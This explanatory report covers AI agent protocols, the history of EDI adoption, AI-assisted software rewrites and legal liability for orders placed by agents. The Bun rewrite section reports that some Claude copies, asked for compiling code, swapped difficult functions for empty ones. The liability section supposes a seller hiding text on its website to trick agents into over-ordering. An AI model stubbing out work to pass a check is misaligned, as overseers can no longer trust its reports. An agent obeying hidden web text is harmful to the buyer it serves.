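AI agents now have their own standards. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, covers how an agent connects to tools such as databases and stock systems. A program called a server sends the agent a list of available tools, describing each one and the inputs it takes. To use a tool, the agent sends the server the tool's name and inputs. The server then runs the tool and returns the result, or requests something it still needs, such as a user's confirmation.

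The Model Context Protocol (MCP) fixes where a tool's name and the query go in a message. The release notes for its July 2026 version, for example, show a request to a tool called "search" with the query "otters" (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Whoever runs the server decides what the tool is called, what it searches and what the results mean. One supplier might call its stock-checking tool "check_stock" and another "inventory_lookup", and only one of these tools might leave out goods already promised to other customers.

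Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, lets one agent give work to another. An agent publishes an "agent card" that describes what it can do and how to reach it. A second agent reads the card, sends a task and receives the result. Cards can now carry a cryptographic signature that shows who issued them. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), developers previously had to write custom code for each pair of agents built with different software. American companies had much the same problem connecting to their suppliers' computers in the 1960s.

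The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), also from Google, covers purchases that an agent makes for someone. Suppose an office manager wants an agent to buy ten boxes of paper once the price falls below $40 a box. In the process that the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes, the manager first approves these conditions on a screen that no language model controls, which creates a signed authorisation. When the price falls, the agent fills a basket and the shop signs it to confirm that it will supply those goods at that price. The agent then signs the specific purchase and sends it, with the manager's authorisation, to the company that holds the payment details. That company checks the purchase against the manager's conditions and issues a payment token. The shop does its own check before taking the payment, and the agent receives receipts for the order and the payment. AP2 calls the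 signed authorisations "mandates", but they are unrelated to legal duties to adopt a technology.

Two competing protocols cover how an agent searches a shop's catalogue or changes a basket, which AP2 does not. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe released the Agentic Commerce Protocol in autumn 2025. Google followed in January 2026 with the Universal Commerce Protocol, developed with retailers and software companies (Forrester, *Agentic Commerce's Success Centers On Overcoming Key Frontiers In Consumer Trust*).

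Eco's *Agentic Commerce Protocol Explained*, a vendor's guide, reports that OpenAI closed the ChatGPT checkout service built on its protocol in March 2026, after only about a dozen Shopify merchants had gone live. The protocol itself continues. In April, Stripe joined the technical council of Google's rival protocol along with Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, according to PROMPTED's *The Merchants are Trying to Tell You*, a newsletter. Stripe also helps maintain OpenAI's protocol, so it may expect the two to coexist for some time.

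### Faster than X12, by measures that are hard to compare

The companies that wrote the main agent protocols have handed them to industry bodies. Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, in December 2025 (McCaffrey 2026, *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*). A2A moved to the same foundation in August 2026. Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, which writes standards for secure login. A working group there will develop it further, according to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*. Rival companies are more likely to build on a protocol if none of them can change it alone.

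The agent protocols have developed faster than X12. The X12 committee took about four years to publish its first five standards, while A2A went from launch to its first stable version in eleven months. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support A2A, up from about 50 a year earlier. Developers download MCP's main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) says monthly downloads have quadrupled this year.

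None of these figures is comparable with X12's 37,000 American users in 1992. Automated systems download the same software kit every time they rebuild a program, so half a billion downloads could come from a much smaller number of developers. An organisation can also support A2A without sending any work through it. The agent protocols were also easier to adopt, because they run over the ordinary web and the large cloud companies have built them into their platforms. A firm that adopted X12 in the 1980s often had to pay for a private network first.

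The protocols are still changing. The July release of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) was incompatible with earlier versions in several ways, and developers who relied on the old session identifiers have to rewrite parts of their software. MCP's maintainers now promise to announce the removal of any feature at least twelve months ahead. That is short compared with EDI, where a working connection can stay in place for many years.

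They also leave most questions of meaning to the firms that use them. The Linux Foundation's announcement credits A2A with a "common semantic model", but Luca Muscariello, an engineer at Cisco, is quoted there calling it "the syntactic layer" and saying that richer semantics are still to be built. His description seems more accurate for business data, because two agents can use A2A to discuss stock without sharing a definition of "in stock". AP2 doesn't specify how to resolve disputes or how one agent can pass its authority to another. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that none of the protocols settles who is legally responsible for what an agent does.

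### Whether language models make shared formats unnecessary

Many of these gaps would matter less if language models could translate any document into any format. This argument is strong for differences in layout. A model can find the total on an invoice whether the label is "Amount due" or "Totale documento". It can also read 40 implementation guides and draft a mapping for each, which would remove much of the work that the guides created for suppliers.

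A firm can have a model read every invoice, or have it write a mapping for each supplier once and let ordinary software apply it. If the model reads every invoice, small error rates add up. Suppose an invoice has 20 fields and errors are independent. A model that reads each field correctly 99% of the time gets the whole invoice right only 82% of the time, and one that is 99.9% accurate per field gets it right 98% of the time. This is why a firm should ask a vendor for accuracy per invoice rather than per field. An error in a mapping affects every invoice from that supplier, but the firm has a good chance of finding it in testing and needs to fix it only once.

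Software can catch some errors. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (Cao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) notes that language models produce loosely structured text, while databases and other business systems accept only exact formats. It proposes checking each output against a fixed definition and having the model try again if the output doesn't fit. This would catch a missing date or a word in the price field, but not the mistake of the supplier that counted a box of ten hoses as "each", because the format of that invoice is correct.

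Better mapping also speeds up only part of connecting a new trading partner. Suppose a connection takes 20 working days, 5 of them for mapping. The other 15 are spent exchanging security details, agreeing on test documents and waiting for the partner's staff to check them. If a model cuts the mapping to half a day, the connection still takes 15.5 days. The firm would save far more time by having an agent read the documents its partner already sends, because it would not need the connection.

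Translation also can't preserve information that the receiving format has no place for. Italy's platform has detailed official rules for converting European invoices into FatturaPA, but it still has to attach lists of the values that didn't fit. A language model might summarize those values more neatly, but the buyer's software would have no field for them until someone added one.

Even a perfect translation does not settle what a message commits each firm to. X12 has separate replies for receipt and acceptance, which people often confuse. The functional acknowledgment confirms that an order arrived in a valid format, while the supplier uses the purchase order acknowledgment to tell the buyer whether it accepts the order. Suppose the hose supplier emails, "Thanks, we've got your order for 400 hoses." An agent at the plant could translate this into either reply. If it records an acceptance,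 the plant may stop looking for another source, even though the supplier hasn't yet checked whether it can make the hoses.

A clerk could make the same mistake, but would probably know how this supplier usually words its emails, or would phone to ask. An agent can also write back and ask. But if the plant wants orders confirmed with no person involved at either firm, the two firms have to agree beforehand which reply counts as a promise. Pupik describes EDI partners signing a trading agreement before they exchanged their first message. AP2 builds a small part of such an agreement into the purchase, since the shop's signature on the basket shows it has promised to supply the goods.

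## Old systems and old ways of working

After two firms agree on what every field of an order means, they still have to get the order into the software that runs each business. They may also have to change how their staff work before the connection saves much. People often call both problems "integration", but a firm can solve one and take years to solve the other. A supplier might connect EDI to its accounting software and still hold every invoice until a manager signs it.

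### From the message to the accounts

After the supplier's translation software converts the car plant's order for 400 brake hoses, the order-entry program checks the price and the plant's credit limit. The stock system reserves the hoses, or adds any shortfall to the production schedule. When the hoses ship, the stock record falls by 400, and the accounting system issues an invoice and adds $2,500 to what the plant owes.

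Each program after the translation software needs its own connection, and a firm can stop at any point.

| Last program the order reaches by itself | What a clerk still types |
|---|---|
| Translation software, which prints it | The order, the stock entry and the invoice |
| Order entry | The stock entry and the invoice |
| Stock system | The invoice |
| Accounting system | Nothing, unless there is a problem with the order |

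Many firms kept EDI separate from their main systems. *Electronic Data Interchange Concepts and Issues* (O'Callaghan and Turner, 1995) describes organisations that ran EDI on a stand-alone computer because the difficulty of connecting it to their mainframe seemed to cancel out the benefits. The mainframe program was often a legacy system, meaning older software that a firm still depends on and finds costly to change or connect. It might have no place for some of the data that customers sent, or need data that they didn't send. It also couldn't interpret an ambiguous order the way a clerk could on paper, so staff had to handle the exceptions by hand.

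Full integration was expensive for a small firm. Iacovou and colleagues cite a 1993 source that put the cost of basic EDI at as little as a few hundred dollars and that of full integration at over $10,000. Suppose retyping an order costs $1 of a clerk's time. A supplier with 10,000 orders a year would recover $10,000 in one year, but a supplier with 300 would need about 33 years, so it would make more sense for the smaller supplier to print the orders and retype them.

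That choice also gave up most of what EDI could do. Copeland and Hwang (1997) point out in *Electronic Data Interchange: Concepts and Effects* that EDI on its own is just another way to format and send data, and that its value depends on how well a firm connects it to everything else. *Key obstacles to EDI success*, a study of small American manufacturers, found that lack of integration was the most significant barrier to success with EDI. The Dutch survey of small firms found no link between integration and gains, but it may have included some firms that connected their systems and then carried on working as before.

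### Why retailers waited for EDI

Retailers could have used EDI in the early 1980s, but most of the delay came before they bought anything. In *Learning by Doing*, Bamfield (1994) studied nine retailers that adopted EDI between 1987 and 1992 and argues that three things had to happen first. Some organisations had to build up know-how and spread it to others, the technology had to become cheaper and better, and managers had to learn to use this kind of data. The managers at these retailers learned from electronic tills, which record each item as it is sold.

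It makes sense that tills came first. A shop that orders shampoo when a manager notices a half-empty shelf gains little from sending the order electronically, because the manager still has to walk the aisles. Once the tills count every bottle sold, software can work out when to reorder, and the manager only has to check unusual orders. The retailer then has a reason to set up an electronic link with its supplier.

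Bamfield's study can't show how much of the delay each cause explains. One of the three causes was the cost and performance of the technology itself, and all nine retailers eventually adopted EDI, which left no permanent holdouts for comparison. But buying the system was not enough to guarantee the expected benefits. Bamfield's second article, *Implementing EDI* (1994), reports that retailers and suppliers rarely achieved the administrative savings they expected.

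### Electric motors and the productivity J-curve

In the best-known account of this kind of delay, a 1990 article, the economist Paul David compared the slow payoff from computers with the slow payoff from electricity in factories. By 1900, two decades after Edison patented his light bulb, electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical drive in American factories, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, a newsletter article on David's work.

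A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned heavy overhead shafts, which drove the machines through belts. The first step towards electricity was usually "group drive", in which an electric motor turned a section of shafting for several machines. This let a factory keep its building, its machines and most of its layout, but left most of the drawbacks of the old system in place.

With "unit drive", each machine had its own motor. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain that factories no longer needed heavy shafts or walls strong enough to hold them up. Owners could use lighter, single-storey buildings, arrange machines in the order that materials passed through them, and change one department without shutting down the whole plant. But few owners wanted to scrap a working factory, so many waited until they had reason to build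 a new one.

Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Over the same decade, manufacturing output grew more than 5% a year faster than the labour and capital it used. For some thirty years before that, the difference had been less than 1% a year. David and Wright credit electricity with part of this faster growth, but they also point to much cheaper power from utilities, strong investment, and the end of mass immigration, which pushed up wages and gave employers more reason to use labour well.

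Reorganising an office should take less time and money than reorganising a factory, because a firm can change who approves an invoice without putting up a building. But a factory eventually wears out, and its owner then has to think about what to build next. An approval rule from 1995 can last indefinitely, so the firm may never have to reconsider it.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson explain in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2018) how reorganisation can make a useful technology look like a failure at first. Suppose a firm has 100 clerks who each process 10,000 invoices a year, a million in total. It buys new software and has ten of them spend a year redesigning the work, so the department processes only 900,000. Measured productivity falls by 10%, although the ten clerks have produced something valuable. Two years later, the same 100 clerks process 1.3 million invoices. Productivity appears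 to have risen by 30% with no extra staff, because nobody recorded the redesign as an investment. Over time, the error in measured productivity dips and then rises, roughly in the shape of a J.

The published version of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), estimates that counting the hidden investment that accompanied computer hardware and software would put American productivity at the end of 2017 15.9% above the official figures. The method infers this investment from share prices. If a company is worth much more than its recorded assets, the model treats part of the difference as the value of things like training and better processes. Overpriced shares would therefore make the hidden investment look larger than it is.

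The J-curve is also hard to test while a technology is new. Weak national productivity figures for AI would be equally consistent with firms reorganising and with firms wasting their money. Evidence from individual firms is more useful for telling these apart.

### Two rewrites by AI in 2026

AI has made it much cheaper to rewrite old software. Bun, a program that developers use to run JavaScript, had 535,496 lines of code in the Zig language, and its developers kept having to fix crashes and memory leaks. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had AI agents translate it into Rust, a language that prevents many of these bugs. Sumner reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that this took 11 days and about $165,000 of AI use at list prices. He thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, the AI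 model he used.

At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One would write a piece of code, two more would review it for faults, and another would correct it. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, meaning that the computer could turn it into a working program, some copies replaced the difficult functions with empty ones. He changed the reviewers' instructions rather than fixing the code himself.

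Sumner also had an unusually good way to tell whether the new version worked. Bun's existing tests contained over a million checks, and because they were written in a third language, they worked on the Rust version too. The agents corrected the code until it passed all of them.

GitHub took longer to rewrite the software behind its Copilot coding agent, but kept releasing new versions throughout. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the company produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks. It replaced the old code in 128 batches, with automated tests and human review, and the old and new parts worked together in the meantime. In GitHub's own account, *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) says a rewrite of this size was unaffordable before agents. Jovanović (2026) notes in *GitHub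 Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that headlines credited it to one engineer and $120,000 of AI use, but that leaves out the reviewers.

Bun's agents added about a million lines of Rust, or 92,000 a day, compared with roughly 7,900 a day at GitHub. The projects differed in many ways, so this is only a rough comparison. Some of the gap is probably because it is slower to replace software piece by piece while people are using it, as most firms would have to do.

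### Records, testing and the switch

Replacing a bank's core system, which keeps its customers' accounts and balances, is harder than either rewrite. Many of these systems use COBOL, a programming language from 1959. An AI model that can translate Zig can probably translate a good deal of COBOL, but a bank also has to move its records to the new system, and neither Bun nor GitHub's project tested that.

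Suppose a bank has two million accounts and 99.5% of them convert without trouble. The other 10,000 don't, perhaps because staff once used a spare address field to note special overdraft terms. Sorting them out at 15 minutes each takes 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. Agents could do much of this, but where the records contradict each other, someone may have to ask the customer.

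The bank then needs to know that the new system gives the right answers. The bank is unlikely to have anything like Bun's million checks, and the old program may be the only complete description of how it calculates interest. A common solution is to run both systems side by side and compare their results. Running them through three month-ends takes three months, however fast the agents wrote the code. The bank can save time by replaying last year's transactions, but a replay won't show how well cash machines, other banks and its own staff work with the new system.

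Switching a bank to a new system is risky because it is hard to undo. If a new version of Bun fails, a developer can reinstall the old one. If a bank's new system fails after three days of live payments, the bank has to copy those payments into the old system before switching back. The bank can limit the damage by moving customers in groups, but then it has to run both systems for longer.

Even Bun took longer to release than to rewrite. When Sumner merged the Rust code into the main version on 14 May, he was not yet confident enough to release it. On 19 July, 66 days later, it still had no official release beyond test versions, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI. But Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, was already running on it by then, so the delay in the official release overstates how long the code took to become usable.

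Most firms that want to use agents don't need to replace their old systems. An agent can write the small program that passes orders from the translation software to order entry, or it can work through the old system's screens as a clerk would. If this cut the cost of integration from $10,000 to $500, the supplier with 300 orders a year would recover the money in 20 months instead of 33 years. The $500 is a guess, but small firms would face the same barrier as in 1993 only if the cost stayed very high.

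A firm can still choose to automate only part of a process. *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026), a position paper on agents in smaller companies, describes a "read-first" agent that can search, compare and draft but can't change anything in the firm's systems. This is a cautious way to start, but if a clerk then types the agent's results into the accounts, the firm is still entering data by hand, as some firms did when their EDI computers printed orders for staff to retype.

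### New tools in old routines

Koch and Wellbrock observe that much office work happens between systems, where employees copy data, compare records and chase approvals. An agent can take over some of these tasks without any reorganisation, much as a factory could attach an electric motor to its existing shafts. This is an advantage over EDI, which often required changes before it saved any labour. The bigger gains may still depend on changing the work. Koch and Wellbrock call it a recurring mistake to buy a tool, send out a training link and expect productivity to rise.

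Many companies seem to have done roughly that. In *Companies still don't quite know what to do with AI*, Peck (2026) describes a dinner for personnel executives at which one guest had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear explanation of what the company had got for it. Brian Elliott of Charter, the workplace consultancy that hosted the dinner, says individuals report being more productive but their companies see hardly any results. Programmers write code faster, for example, but companies are no quicker at working out what to do with it.

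Much of this evidence comes from people who sell advice on reorganising companies. Anthropic has the opposite interest, since it wants investors to expect rapid growth, yet its filing to go public lists "natural resistance to change within organizations" as an obstacle. Peck also cites Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, who found that revenue per worker and profit margins were flat at S&P 500 companies outside the seven largest technology firms. That could be because firms have failed to redesign work, or because they don't use AI enough to affect their results.

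The companies that report progress have mostly concentrated on a few processes. Lazzaro (2026), in *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons*, interviewed executives at four of them. Two of the four, Kyndryl and Salesforce, had bought or built plenty of automation before they decided what to use it for. Kyndryl, a technology services company, spent its first year counting agents, then decided that the count revealed little and looked at whole business processes instead. Salesforce went from hundreds of agents to a few that it expected to bring specific benefits.

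The most concrete result comes from Freeport-McMoRan, a mining company, where agents processed about $500 million of sales invoices for one product line in six months. The company chose sales invoices because they were high-volume, handled largely by hand and based on data that agents could handle well. The invoices are complicated because the price depends on which by-products each load contains. The company plans to extend the agents to other product lines.

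The $500 million is the value of the invoices, not the amount saved. If the average load were worth $1 million, that would be only 500 invoices. Freeport-McMoRan reports "significant cost savings" but gives no figure. The four companies are evidence that firms can make agents work within a year or so, but we can't infer from them how often firms succeed, because Lazzaro chose them all for ranking highly in their use of agents.

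The process of sending sales invoices is also fairly easy to change, because a firm can do it without its customers' help and one department may control most of it. Bun was easier still, because Sumner could decide by himself that agents would review each other's code and that nobody would read all million lines before he merged them. Few managers have that much control over how an invoice gets paid.

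At the car plant, an agent can spot the 20 missing hoses within a minute. But suppose the plant's rules require the warehouse supervisor to confirm the shortage and the purchasing manager to sign the correction, which takes three days. The agent saves a clerk some time, but the invoice still isn't processed any sooner. The missing hoses are worth $125, so the plant could let the agent settle any discrepancy under $200 by itself. Changing the limit in the software might take an afternoon, but getting the warehouse, purchasing and finance departments to agree to it could take months, especially if none of them wants to answer for the agent's mistakes.

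## Liability: who answers for an automated act

If an agent's mistake affects only the plant's own departments, any loss stays inside the company, but once it reaches another firm, the two firms need a contract or a law to settle who answers for it. Suppose the plant needs 1,000 brake hoses and its software orders 10,000. At $6.25 each, the order comes to $62,500 instead of $6,250, and nobody notices until the supplier has made and delivered the hoses.

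A dispute over this order could depend on any of four questions. Does a message that no person wrote or read bind the plant? Did someone with authority approve it? What would prove which number the plant sent? Who pays for the 9,000 hoses the plant doesn't want? The plant could admit that the order was valid, authorised and correctly recorded, and still argue that the supplier should have queried an order ten times the usual size.

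### What EDI partners agreed in advance

Early EDI users couldn't be sure that their orders were binding. Under American sales law, a contract for goods worth $500 or more generally needs a signed written record, and it was uncertain whether a computer file counted. *The Commercial Use of Electronic Data Interchange*, an American Bar Association report (Fry, Boss and colleagues, 1990), concluded that existing law could not guarantee that contracts made through EDI were enforceable. It recommended that trading partners sign an agreement first, and supplied a model. The European Commission provided a model agreement for Europe in its *Commission Recommendation of 19 October 1994 relating to the legal aspects* (1994).

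NAESB's *Model Electronic Data Interchange Trading Partner Agreement*, a 1990s form for the American gas industry, shows how such a contract would treat the hose order. Each firm adopts a code as its signature. A message with the code counts as signed and in writing, and neither firm may challenge it for being electronic. If the firms have chosen to require acceptance, the order creates no obligation until the plant receives the supplier's acceptance.

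The code is also enough to show that the message came from the plant, so the plant would find it hard to disown an order that a temporary employee sent without permission.

The agreement relies for proof on the functional acknowledgment, the automatic receipt for a message. If the supplier fails to send one, the plant's record of the order prevails over the supplier's. That rule would help if the plant had sent an order for 1,000 and the supplier's computer had recorded 10,000, but here both firms' records show 10,000.

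The agreement helps much less with the loss. It rules out claims for indirect losses from an error in transmission, whoever was at fault, but doesn't specify who pays for the extra hoses. That depends on the sales contract and the general law of mistake. An American court may release a buyer from a seriously mistaken order if the seller had reason to know of the mistake. A plant that had ordered 1,000 hoses every month for five years would have a good argument.

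Legislation later covered firms that had no such agreement. UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that drafts model trade laws for countries to adopt, studied EDI's legal problems for years before completing its Model Law on Electronic Commerce in 1996. Under the model law, a contract isn't invalid just because the parties made it electronically. If a firm programs a computer to act automatically, the computer's messages count as the firm's own. The recipient can rely on a message as received unless it knew, or should have known with reasonable care, that there was a transmission error.

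The American Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 defines an "electronic agent" as a program that starts or answers a transaction without a person reviewing it. The act allows two such programs to form a contract even if nobody at either firm knows about it. Nathan and Watson, in *Electronic Signatures, Agreements & Documents*, count 47 states that had adopted the act. A federal law of 2000 also recognises contracts made by electronic agents.

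The 1999 act also covers errors. Suppose the plant and the supplier agree that each will check for orders more than twice the usual size. If the plant does its check but misses the error, and the supplier has switched off a check that would have caught it, the plant can escape the mistaken order. Without an agreed check, the law of mistake usually applies.

### Proving that an e-invoice is genuine

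E-invoices had to satisfy the tax authority as well as the buyer and seller. In the EU, a business usually needs a valid invoice to reclaim the value-added tax it has paid. On an invoice for €62,500 plus 20% tax, the tax is €12,500, so a buyer has good reason to avoid any format the tax authority might reject.

An EU directive of 2001 required member states to accept e-invoices, but only if firms could guarantee who had issued them and that nobody had changed them. Firms could do this with an advanced electronic signature. The supplier's software computes a short code from the invoice and locks it with a secret key. The buyer's software checks the code with a matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed the invoice, for example by raising the amount from 1,000 to 10,000.

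The other standard method was EDI under an agreement with suitable security procedures. The directive used the definition of EDI in the 1994 recommendation. The European Committee for Standardization's *Commission Recommendation 1994/820/EC October 1994, proposed revision* (2006) proposed updates to bring the recommendation into line with the 2001 rules. Member states could also accept other methods or demand a stricter signature. Germany required a qualified signature, which needed a certificate from an approved provider and a secure device such as a smart card. Paper invoices needed no signature.

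A 2010 directive, in force from January 2013, let each business choose how to show that its invoices were genuine. It could use ordinary controls that link an invoice to the goods, such as matching it with the order and delivery record, as careful buyers already did. Signatures and EDI remained acceptable but were no longer the standard options.

Neither signatures nor matching can guarantee that a genuine invoice is right. If the plant's software orders 10,000 hoses by mistake and the supplier bills for them, the signature will be valid and the invoice will match the order.

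### Who refunds a payment

Open banking rules are clearer about who bears a loss, at least when the customer never approved the payment. Suppose a fault at a payment company takes £2,000 from a customer's account. Under British rules based on EU law, the customer's bank must normally refund the money by the end of the next business day. The bank can then reclaim it from the payment company if that company was responsible. The company has to show that the payment was properly authenticated and recorded, and that no technical fault affected its part of the process.

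The company must also hold insurance or a similar guarantee, so that a small start-up can repay a large bank. The customer doesn't have to work out which company's software failed, or wait for the companies to agree.

A customer who approves £10,000 instead of £1,000 has authorised the payment, so this refund rule doesn't apply. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most consumers whom fraudsters trick into approving a bank transfer, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally. This requirement doesn't cover a mistaken order to an honest supplier, because that isn't fraud.

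### How much delay legal doubt caused

The American record shows neither a jump in adoption after the law changed nor firms that said they were ready to adopt but were waiting for the law. These would be the best evidence that legal doubt held adoption back. X12 already had tens of thousands of users seven years before the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, and the electronic share of manufacturers' shipments barely rose between 1999 and 2000. A single year is too short to rule out a slower effect, but clearly not all firms had been waiting for legislation.

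Fry and colleagues found the law inadequate, but that doesn't show that firms waited for it to improve. Legal doubt was not among the main factors in the studies of small firms, though it may still have mattered where the surveys didn't ask about it.

Trading partner agreements did take time and money. Suppose a lawyer charges $300 an hour and spends two hours on each agreement. A supplier with 40 customers would pay $24,000, more than twice the $10,000 annual cost of EDI in the earlier example. A large buyer could draft one form and send it to everyone. Many small suppliers presumably signed whatever they received without paying a lawyer to review it, and so accepted the buyer's terms.

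The case that the law delayed adoption is strongest for e-invoicing, because signature rules put a burden on e-invoices that paper invoices didn't have. But removing those rules wasn't enough to make e-invoicing common everywhere. Ten years after the 2010 directive took effect, e-invoices were still rare in Poland and Bulgaria, and Italy's rapid rise came only with its mandate. Finland, which reached near-universal use without a mandate, was more flexible about signatures, which suggests that strict rules may have slowed adoption elsewhere. But Finnish banks also helped to deliver e-invoices, so the signature rules can't explain the whole difference.

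Legal doubt probably delayed many EDI connections by weeks or months, and e-invoicing in the strictest countries by several years. It doesn't explain why either technology took decades to spread. For open banking, the refund rules and the duty to give access arrived too close together for anyone to separate their effects.

### Whether an AI agent's order binds its user

Anthropic told investors in its 2026 share prospectus that it is unclear when, or whether, an agent's action legally binds the person or organisation that deployed it (The Free Press Journal, *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*). Companies list a wide range of risks in a prospectus, partly because investors can sue over omissions, so the statement isn't a prediction that courts will refuse to enforce orders placed by agents.

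In an ordinary American sale, a plant that sets up an AI agent to buy parts would probably be bound by the agent's orders. The 1999 definition of an electronic agent fits an AI agent that orders brake hoses, even though nobody then had a language model in mind. The plant would have little chance of escaping an order merely because no employee had read it.

In 2024, UNCITRAL adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which clearly covers AI (UNCITRAL, 2025). It applies to systems whose output can vary even when the input is the same. The law attributes an action to the party identified by the firms' agreed procedure or, if they have none, to the person who used the system to take that action, even if the result was unexpected. The model law has no force until a country enacts it, but the UN Information Service (2024) notes that over 100 jurisdictions have enacted UNCITRAL's earlier texts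 on electronic commerce.

The best-known case of a company denying responsibility for its AI is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and apply for a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy didn't allow this. Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot said, but a tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

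Moffatt's case gives only limited support for enforcing contracts made by an AI agent. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. It found that the airline had carelessly given false information, not that the chatbot had made a contract. Still, the case shows that a company can expect little sympathy if it blames its own software.

The objection that existing law is already good enough is therefore strong. Blycha and colleagues disagree. They point out that the agent protocols have no rule on legal responsibility, call this a "legal attribution gap", and propose a register that ties each agent to a legal person. Yet they also cite *Moffatt*, and argue that published accounts of agents going wrong make such harm foreseeable. A firm that knows agents can behave unpredictably would find it hard to use that as an excuse. Both points suggest that ordinary law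 can hold a firm liable for an agent it uses, even if slowly.

Some of the gap is real, though, because the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, doesn't apply neatly to software. If a human buyer exceeds their authority, the supplier may be able to sue the buyer personally. An AI agent isn't a legal person and has no money, so the supplier can only seek compensation from the firm that used it or the company that made it.

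Instructions to agents can also be vague. If the plant says "keep us supplied at a good price" instead of "order 1,000 hoses", the agent could order 10,000. *Agentic commerce*, an article from the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, quotes the legal scholar LH Scholz, who argues that vague instructions to an algorithm can't supply the intent that a contract needs. Under UNCITRAL's model law, this isn't an obstacle to attributing the order to the user, because the user doesn't need to have had that particular order in mind.

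Mistakes are harder to resolve. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered cryptocurrency trades that software had made at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether one side had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake, the court looked mainly at what the programmer knew when writing the program. That makes sense for a program that follows fixed rules, but if an AI agent picks the price or quantity itself, it is much less clear whose knowledge should count. UNCITRAL considered a rule on this for its 2024 model law but left the question to judges.

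### Proof and permission

An agent makes it harder to prove who approved an order. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* reports that Chris Ward, head of enterprise payments at the US bank Truist, built working agents in about ten minutes. He doubted that Truist's systems would distinguish their activity from his own. If an agent uses a manager's login, the bank's records attribute the agent's orders to the manager.

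A separate login for the agent would solve part of this, but the bank or supplier may also need to know whether the agent had permission for this particular order. Meena Athinathan of the consulting firm Cognizant told the same conference that a bank should confirm that it has the right customer and the right agent, that the agent has permission, and that the customer intended the action. The Agent Payments Protocol's signed authorisations help with some of these checks because they record the conditions a person approved. They work less well for an instruction such as "keep us supplied at a good price", which has no clear limit for a computer to check.

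With old EDI software, a firm could usually reproduce a result by running the same file through the same version of the program. An AI agent may produce 1,000 on one run and 10,000 on the next, so the firm can't establish what happened the first time by running it again. The plant needs to keep the original instruction, the information the agent read and a log of every action. UNCITRAL lists operation logs among the information that the law might require firms to disclose, but its model law doesn't itself require any firm to keep them.

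### Who pays when the agent is wrong

Under the 2024 model law, a business by default bears the risk of its own automated system's output. But under an optional rule, the supplier can't rely on the order for 10,000 hoses if the plant couldn't reasonably have expected its agent to place it, and the supplier knew or should have known that the plant didn't expect it.

The plant has to meet both conditions. If it knew its agent sometimes confused packs with single items, it would probably fail the test. If this was its first order from the supplier, the supplier might have had no reason to think 10,000 was strange. The rule also covers interference by outsiders. If a seller hid text on its website that tricked agents into ordering ten times too many, it could hardly claim it didn't know the plant's order was a mistake.

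American law gives some protection to a person who makes a mistake while dealing with a machine. If someone mistakenly types 10,000 into a website that offers no chance to correct it, the 1999 act may let them cancel, provided they act quickly and return what they received. But this rule covers an individual's error, so it wouldn't help the plant if its AI agent entered the wrong number.

The plant might try to recover the $56,250 cost of the extra hoses from the company that sold it the agent. But many software contracts limit the seller's liability to about a year's fees. If the agent costs $400 a year, the plant would bear nearly all the loss under such a clause. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its liability caps may not be "enforceable or adequate" for claims about autonomous agents. That is a concern for Anthropic's investors, but it could help a customer with a large loss.

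*Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also given some indemnities, or promises to cover another party's losses, with no upper limit. American Banker reports that customers with agent accounts at Robinhood, an American brokerage, instead accept all risk for the orders their agents place, though Robinhood keeps the money in a separate account and lets them set spending limits.

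The EU's new product liability directive will rarely help a business. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. A person can claim for harm from a defective product without proving that the maker was careless. As Blycha and colleagues note, courts must take into account a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. But only individuals can claim, and only for injury or for damage to property or data that they don't use solely for work, so the plant could not use the directive to recover its $56,250.

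Insurance could fill some of the gap, but the largest risks get most of the attention. Anthropic warns that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover. Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* reports that the company's existing policies may not provide enough cover either. An order for 9,000 unwanted hoses is a far smaller loss, but a firm that uses agents for ordering still needs to know whether its policy covers such a mistake.

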